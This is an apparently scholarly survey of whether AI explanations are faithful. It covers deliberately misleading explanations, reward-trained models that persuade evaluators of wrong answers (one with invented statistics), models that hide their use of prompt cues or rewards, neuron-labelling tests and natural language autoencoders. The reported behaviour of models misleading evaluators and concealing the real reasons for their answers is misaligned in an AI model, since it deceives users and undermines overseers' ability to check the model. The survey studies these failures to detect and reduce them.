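Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. They showed 47 law students the 37 features in the records and asked which ones a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend, and which it should leave out. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

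Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two desired features. It was a readable set of if-then rules, so they knew how it worked. To produce explanations of the model, a program searched for other sets of rules that gave nearly the same outputs but met different requirements about which features to mention. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

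| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions the desired features | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the differences are too large to dismiss. The students trusted the model when the explanation left out race and gender, even though they had been warned in the instructions that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

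The experiment measures fidelity and trust. It doesn't need a separate score for faithfulness, because anyone can compare the third explanation with the real rules and see that it names the wrong features. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even with perfect fidelity. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The model uses the forbidden one and the explanation names the permitted one, so the explanation and the model agree on every case.

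Six more students could explore several explanations for themselves, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that users are harder to mislead when the developer doesn't choose the explanation.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary training could mislead people without anyone intending it. They used two small language models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

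For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. After training, 35 experienced readers judged whether answers were correct, and 10 students who knew the programming language did the same for programs, without knowing which came from the trained models. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten per program, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

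| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't making less effort.

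In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues also trained comparison models by rewarding true correctness. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

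The experiment is strong evidence that training for approval can make text more convincing without making it more accurate, at least when evaluators have little time. It measured correctness rather than faithfulness, so it doesn't show that the arguments became less faithful.

### When a reward favours hiding the reason

Ferreira and colleagues did measure faithfulness, by removing a cue and checking whether the model's answer changed, as in other hidden-cue tests. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, in two settings. In the first, the model had to solve an algebra problem, and the prompt contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the second, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone with a particular profession, such as a toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

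In the algebra setting, the reward model gave correct answers lower scores when the model admitted in its explanation that it had used the solution. That penalty makes sense in itself, because using the solution broke a rule. But the reward model couldn't penalise responses that broke the same rule without admitting it, so responses scored higher when they left the admission out.

Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy in algebra from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the gain probably came from picking out correct answers rather than from heavier use of the solution, because the advantage of having the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. The evidence is clearer in the pronoun setting, where stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% and the effect of naming the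 profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of its own responses, one scored high and one scored low. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the cue and the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present. In the pronoun setting, training with the larger of two reward models raised the unfaithful share from 13.7% to 20.8%. When they took the majority answer from 16 samples, it rose from 14.1% to 25.0%. With the smaller reward model, the share fell to 13.2% and 9.8% respectively. In algebra it rose with both reward models, by 0.9 to 6.8 percentage points. Training for approval therefore made explanations less faithful in most of these comparisons.

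Their remedy is to give the reward model information about what caused the answer. If removing the cue changes the answer, they add a sentence to the response saying that the cue was used, before the reward model scores it. A response that leaves out the cue then loses its advantage. Compared with ordinary reward models, this reduced the share of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. The effect was large for pronouns, where one version cut the share from 20.8% to 10.7%, but small for algebra. The method also requires someone to know in advance which cue to remove.

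### Tailoring an explanation to its reader

Jacovi and Goldberg give a more general reason to expect such problems, arguing that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer and not a property of the explanation. People explain things to learn, check their understanding, teach, assign blame, justify or persuade. Training a model to persuade conflicts with the interests of readers, who want to understand the decision. The conflict is worst when the answer is wrong, because a persuasive explanation could hide a mistake that a faithful one could help the reader notice.

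Training on human rationales can create this incentive too. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a film review that mentions Iran, where a selector relies on "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". People would avoid citing a country as their reason for disliking a film, so a selector that learns to copy human highlights scores better by leaving "Iran" out. Jacovi and Goldberg call this an incentive to "lie". The selector may not intend to mislead, but their argument doesn't depend on intention, because training rewards the misleading highlight either way.

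A defender of tailoring can reply that every explanation has to suit someone. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves draw on research finding that people usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank something, but not why he chose water over tea. A full list of causes would be too long to use, so an explainer has to guess which comparison the reader has in mind, and the reader's reaction can show whether the guess was right.

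This is a good defence of choosing among true statements. The toy model gives "Spielberg's film is wonderful" 4 points. Someone who asks why it got 4 points rather than 3 needs to hear about "wonderful", and someone who asks why it got 4 rather than 1 needs to hear about "Spielberg". The defence doesn't justify telling either of them that "Spielberg" had no effect on the score.

Developers could therefore test explanations for faithfulness first, and use ratings only to choose among those that pass. People could still accept wrong answers, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer can be convincing. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* compared five methods that were about equally faithful on brain scans. The more plausible methods still tended to produce more convincing explanations of wrong answers, though five methods are too few for a statistical test.

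### Rewarding faithfulness itself

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, replaced approval with a reward based on an intervention:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer. For example, why did Jordan stay late to finish a colleague's report: to be helpful or to take credit?
2. Insert a word or an opinion and ask again. The question might now say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late.
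3. Have the model explain its second answer.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is the case. Otherwise give 0.

Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would average only 0.5.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on questions from two datasets, with either random words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" inserted. They measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They tested the models on new questions from the same datasets and on two other datasets.

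| Model and type of insertion | Same datasets, before and after | Other datasets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains carried over to other datasets for opinions, but hardly at all for random words, where both final scores are close to zero. Training on one type of insertion also did little to improve scores on the other. The largest such gain on new questions from the same datasets was from 0.05 to 0.18, for Llama trained on opinions and tested on random words. (The paper's text reverses the direction, but its results table gives it as stated here.) The models seem to have learned mostly to mention a particular kind of influence. A model trained this way on teachers' opinions might still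 fail to mention that a director's name had affected its verdict on a film.

An explanation can also mention an inserted word without showing that it affected the answer. In one question, "tutorially" was inserted into an option so that Remy would "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion", which changed Llama's answer. The trained model explained that Remy would carry on without worrying whether the directions were accurate or "tutorially" organised. This explanation received the full reward because it contained the word, but readers couldn't tell from it that the word had changed the answer. The reward is only a proxy for faithfulness and, like approval, can rise without the explanations becoming more faithful.

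Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered before training and didn't update the labels as the models changed. They also acknowledge that part of the gain may therefore come from the models' answers shifting towards the old labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion.

Nobody rated how convincing the new explanations were, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would like them less. This matters because developers may train a model for human approval afterwards. Ferreira and colleagues warn that later training could undo gains in faithfulness if nobody checks for it.

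## Do English labels describe what neurons and features do?

A self-explanation comes from the model itself. The English label of a neuron or feature, such as "words of praise", comes from someone who studies the model from outside. The usual way to make one has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts and record how active the unit (the neuron or feature) is on each.
2. Pick out the few texts on which it is most active.
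3. Ask a person or a language model what those texts have in common, and write down the answer.

Researchers find most features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $h$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Each place in the list belongs to one feature with its own fixed direction, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its number, plus a constant. Training minimises the following quantity, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives as the standard objective, where the first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises a list with too much in it, and $\lambda$ sets the balance:

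$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that nothing in this formula rewards features that people can read. People add the labels afterwards, so the labels need to be tested separately.

The three steps almost guarantee a plausible label. Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 texts and the labeller sees only the ten that activate it most. If most of those ten are about songs, the label "songs" will convince anyone who checks it against the same ten, even if the other 4,990 have nothing to do with music.

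### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in real neurons. They gave the language model BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections and identified the sentences that most activated each neuron in its final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that reported events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to descriptions of people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

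Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was a unit's top ten or a random draw. Some of the top tens came from random directions in BERT's activations instead of neurons.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 20 of 25 sets | 2 |
| Furthest along a random direction | 27 of 33 sets | 6 |
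| At random | 4 of 29 sets | 11 |

The annotators found fewer themes in the random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining them. But random directions did as well as neurons, and there is no particular reason to think that BERT uses a randomly chosen direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the neighbours change with the collection. Annotators' habits contributed too, with one finding an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another finding 1.6.

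Some directions did keep a stable meaning. For about 1.6% of the pairs of a common word and a neuron, the word's frequency rose steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections, or fell steadily in all four. That would almost never happen by chance. A pattern found in one collection is therefore a hypothesis to test on another.

### Labels for 307,200 neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both the labelling and the testing in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read texts together with one neuron's activation at each word and wrote a label for the neuron. It then used the label alone to guess the activations. The *simulation score* is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations over ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

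The team did this for every neuron in a version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. OpenAI also notes that a neuron may respond to many unrelated things, or to something people have no word for, and that a label describes only a correlation, so even a high-scoring one may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

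A label can also score highly on familiar texts despite a simple mistake. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score will reflect the error only if "2001" appears in the test texts. If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%.

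EleutherAI, a research group, similarly describes a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Simulation scoring gives higher scores to labels that cover all the activating texts, even if they also cover many others. Scores are also higher when the test includes the texts that activate the feature most strongly. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested labels only on random fragments of text, the scores fell significantly, though sparse-autoencoder features still did better than the alternatives.

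### Does the unit fire when the label applies?

Huang and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a label is correct if the unit fires (has an activation above zero) on all the texts that fit the label and on no others. Suppose that 100 texts in a test set fit the label "years". The unit fires on 60 of them, and on 200 texts in all. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.6, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{60}{200} = 0.3, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 + 0.3} = 0.4$$

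A label has lower precision when it covers texts that don't make the unit fire, and lower recall when it leaves out texts that do. To check for both errors, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list words that fit a label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for anything else that made the neuron fire.

They tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8 in the earlier work, which were the top 0.6% of all labels. On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the labels did contain real information, but they missed about half of what made the neurons fire. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

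The test may be too strict because it counts any activation above zero, while the labeller saw only the strongest activations. A label could therefore describe a neuron's strong responses well and still have low recall. That would explain some of the errors on Philadelphia, but not the neuron's failure to activate on Thursday.

Vague wording makes labels hard to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only pizza toppings. A reader can stretch such a label to fit almost any example, which makes it more convincing but less informative. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

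Labels can be much more accurate for a network designed to be readable. A common score, also described in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, is the share of new texts for which a language model correctly predicts from the label whether the unit fires. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o mini labelled 100 neurons and then predicted whether each of 20 new texts would make the neuron fire. Half of the texts did, so guessing would give 50%. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for a network that allows only a few neurons to be active at once, but 56.5% for an ordinary one. An ordinary network with as many neurons as the sparse one reached only 66.7%, so the improvement came mostly from the sparse activity.

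### Readable features in a random network

Even an accurate label of this kind may not describe anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A larger language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature.

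In many settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, and the results overlapped in the largest. Scores were near chance in a control where every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so the test could produce low scores.

A random network can have readable features because each word normally enters it as the same vector. Random weights scramble that vector the same way each time, so a feature can still respond to one particular word. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words.

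Heap and colleagues accept that labels for the random networks may be faithful. "This feature responds to the word 'stop'" can be true whether or not the network has learned anything. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that a trained network's features contain more than a random network's, but they don't claim that the trained features contain nothing more. As with alignment maps, a random copy of the network provides the baseline for the score.

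### What a unit responds to and what it does

All the labels so far describe what activates a unit and leave out how the unit affects the rest of the network. OpenAI's summary gives an example. A neuron that is active at full stops might cause the network to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" is correct in both cases, but switching the neuron off would cause different mistakes.

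Huang and colleagues' second test measures a neuron's effect on the model's output. It uses interchange interventions from causal abstraction, which copy an internal state from one input to another. For example, suppose a model answers "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The test replaces a neuron's activation on that prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to "2001". If the answer is still "2024", the label "years" may describe what triggers the neuron, but it gives the wrong prediction about the neuron's effect on this task.

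They ran such tests on GPT-2 XL with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. They swapped groups of neurons with similar labels, since a layer may spread a concept over many neurons. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing the same number of neurons at random. Labels about numbers did better than random choice on some tests.

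Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words, without using labels. These neurons had much larger effects than the ones chosen by their labels. In the first layer, the best 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the layers did contain smaller groups of neurons with the right effect, but the labels failed to identify them. Even this smaller group contained hundreds of neurons, however, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected. A single neuron may be too small a unit for a label about behaviour.

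Researchers can label a unit's effects directly by amplifying it, letting the model write, and describing how the text changes. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores features by whether people or models can make sense of such changes, and finds that this explains some features that other scores miss. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed descriptions based on a feature's output and a way to test them. The test amplifies the feature and two random ones, then gives a language model the label and the three resulting sets of texts. The label passes if the model picks the set produced by the labelled feature, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. This is far easier than predicting "2001", because the label only has to match the right texts better than it matches those from two unrelated features.

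### Writing new texts from a label

A label's author has already seen the texts it has to fit. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, remove this advantage by having a language model write new texts from the label alone and checking whether they activate the feature. They also use the check to train a better labeller:

1. Train a language model to produce existing labels from features' directions.
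2. Have it write six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features.
3. Have another model write four texts from each candidate, and record the highest activation that any of them produces.
4. Train the labeller to prefer the best candidate to one that did worse, then repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved labeller.

GPT-5 labelled one feature in Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence full of such verbs did not activate the feature, although the label sounds like something a language model would need. The trained labeller wrote that the feature responds to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three invented titles activated it about four times as strongly as the previous highest activation.

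The next table averages the published results over two layers in each of three models, with 300 features per layer. The first test counts how many of ten new texts bring the feature to at least half of its highest recorded activation. The second checks only whether five texts written to fit the label activate the feature more, on average, than five unrelated texts. The third is the output test with three sets of texts. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts features and their labels.

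| Labels | New texts that strongly activate the feature | Labels that pass the input test | Labels that pass the output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default, by GPT-4o mini | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| By GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| By Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| By SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

With the best of these labels, about half of the new texts fail to activate the feature strongly. Results were well below the averages in one middle layer of Gemma 2 27B, where the default labels passed the output test 33% of the time, no better than guessing, and no method exceeded 40%. In the smaller Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues found that their labels for late layers passed the input test more than 80% of the time, but results on the output test kept falling towards the end of the network. People can therefore know fairly well what activates a late-layer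 feature without knowing how it affects the model's output.

SAEExplainer has an advantage in the first column because its training rewarded almost the same thing that the column measures. When He and colleagues optimised harder for that reward, by raising the number of candidate labels per feature from two to ten, more of the new texts activated the features, but fewer labels passed the output test. Better evidence comes from three people who used the labels to choose which of two similar texts activated a feature. They were right for an average of 43.7 out of 50 features with SAEExplainer's labels and 31 with Neuronpedia's default ones, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

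Testing a label on texts written from it also can't show that the label is too narrow. If the feature responds to capitalized "Hates" anywhere, every film title containing the word will activate it, and a label that mentions only film titles will get a perfect score. To find the error, someone would have to try the word outside film titles, or look through the other texts that activate the feature, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons.

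### What a label is still good for

Researchers can still use a label that fails the causal test to choose which neurons to study. Nobody can run careful experiments on all 307,200 neurons, and Huang and colleagues accept that GPT-4's labels are useful for exploring hypotheses. A wrong label then only wastes some time, as long as researchers run the experiment before drawing a conclusion.

A unit can also serve as a detector even if it doesn't affect the model's output. If a feature fires on nearly all insults and on little else, a moderator can use it to find insults. The unit labeled "years" would be a poor detector, because it would miss 40 of the 100 texts about years, and 140 of its 200 alarms would be false.

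An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour needs a label that has passed a causal test on that behaviour. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that, on most tasks, using labels to choose which GPT-2 XL neurons to edit works about as well as choosing neurons at random. Anyone who cites a label to explain an answer needs the same kind of test. It may be true that the "postcode" feature was active when the model refused the loan, but the model might have refused it even if the feature had been inactive.

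## Can a model's activations be translated faithfully into English?

A label describes one neuron or feature across many texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which describes a whole activation from a single text. It consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the *reconstructor* turns the English back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the English must have carried much of the original's information.

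Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The subtitle is accurate only if the text is true of the activation, and the training doesn't check this.

### The round trip

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and save the activation $h$ from one layer and position. For most of the Claude experiments, the layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network.
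2. Give the verbaliser, a copy of the target model, a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one word in this prompt. The verbaliser writes an explanation.
3. Give the explanation to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model that ends at the layer $h$ came from. It produces a reconstructed activation $\hat{h}$.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour explanations with a high reward, $-\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$.

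A copy of the model writes nonsense when first given an activation in place of a word, so the verbaliser and the reconstructor both need a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The researchers trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. During later reinforcement learning, a penalty grows as the verbaliser's choice of words drifts from what it learned in the warm start.

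Researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing $\bar{h}$ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. After the warm start, scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

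Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The two models could develop a private code in which "banana" stands for legal documents. The verbaliser could also copy out the input, which would be true but uninformative. The warm start and the penalty keep the text fluent and plausible, but they don't ensure that it is true. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The verbaliser learns its style from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, and the researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

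### Evidence that the explanations are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it rhymed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned "rabbit" as a likely ending. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

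$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier located the plan.

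Another case led researchers to a problem in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first obvious clue in the prompt. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. In five such conversations, the explanations kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such examples. The Russian replies alone might have raised the same suspicion, but the explanations also showed how early the model represented the language.

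The researchers also looked for private codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes lowered the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also found no private code in one publicly released autoencoder.

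However, the two parts of an autoencoder can develop a code, using wording whose meaning only they share. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small autoencoders on invented stories and marketplace scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. For the affected details, 53% to 89% of the claims mattered to the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% mattered to one trained separately.

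Explanations can also help an investigator. In an Anthropic test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This shows that the explanations contain useful leads, but an explanation can provide a useful lead even if many of its details are wrong.

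### How often are the claims false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract checkable claims from the explanations and compare them with the input text. They found a substantial rate of confabulation, meaning specific claims that nothing in the text supports. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Training should therefore have discouraged false claims, but their rate stayed roughly flat.

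Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and truth separately. They gave one language model the same three jobs, with different information for each:

- To measure usefulness, it saw only the explanation and answered questions about the hidden text, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the text's real continuation from ten options.
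- To measure support, it saw the text and the explanation, split the explanation into single claims and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- To measure writing quality, it saw only the explanation and counted unclear, inconsistent and repetitive passages.

These are the results for four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models:

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly | Right continuation chosen |
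|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be mostly false and still useful. The text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives three different real names, all invented. A reader would still learn that the sentence reveals somebody's real name, which is enough to recognise the continuation.

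Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They combined the share of bad claims $R$ and the number of writing defects per explanation $D$ in an index, relative to their values $R_0$ and $D_0$ after the warm start:

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R}{R_0} + \frac{D}{D_0}\right)$$

The correlation between this index and the variance explained was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. But the index makes the rise in false claims look larger than it was. If the share of bad claims grows from 70% to 80% and writing defects grow from 0.7 to 1.5 per explanation, which is close to the published changes, the index rises from 1 to 1.64. Nearly nine-tenths of that increase comes from the writing defects. The published share of bad claims rose by no more than 11 percentage points.

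This makes the two trends easier to reconcile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw writing quality decline steadily, and a rise of a few points in false claims might look roughly flat. The studies used different target models, texts and judges. Lek's team also cut explanations off at 150 tokens, while Anthropic's could run to almost 500. Nobody has run both measurements on the same autoencoder throughout its training.

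Neither figure covers claims about the model's computation, such as "the model is planning a rhyme", which matter most to someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer. Lek's team excluded such claims from their count, and Anthropic's team checked only claims about the input, such as "the text mentions King Jungjong", which anyone can check by reading the text. The error rate for claims about computation is unknown and could be higher or lower than 76% to 93%.

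### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that such claims are true. Suppose the first half of an explanation links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second half describes the state's role by saying that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Replacing the second half with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the reward only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstructed activation. The reward therefore tests whether a text identifies a state, and a text can do that while misdescribing the state's role.

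Two experiments support the first part of this argument, that identifying an activation doesn't require accurate details. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn competing explanations into activations and checked which came closest to the real one. The verbaliser's explanation came closest in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. It came closer than copies of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. However, the test treats the verbaliser's explanation as the true one. If that explanation already contained several false claims, one more might make little difference.

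Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from the released Qwen autoencoder. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably harmed reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the method missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation.

The editing experiments are the best reply to the argument. The change from "rabbit" to "mouse" is weaker evidence, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and may have just made the model more likely to write it. In the other experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random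 change. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so the researchers concluded that the explanation had captured a belief behind the model's choice.

The critics accept that the state affects the choice, but say the added vector may work like a new sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised, which the model could follow whatever the original state represented. To test this, someone could apply the same edit when the prompt asks for an even number and mentions no reward. If the model switches to odd numbers there too, the edit acts as a new instruction, and its success would be weak evidence about the original state. The result would need repeating in any case, because the model's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

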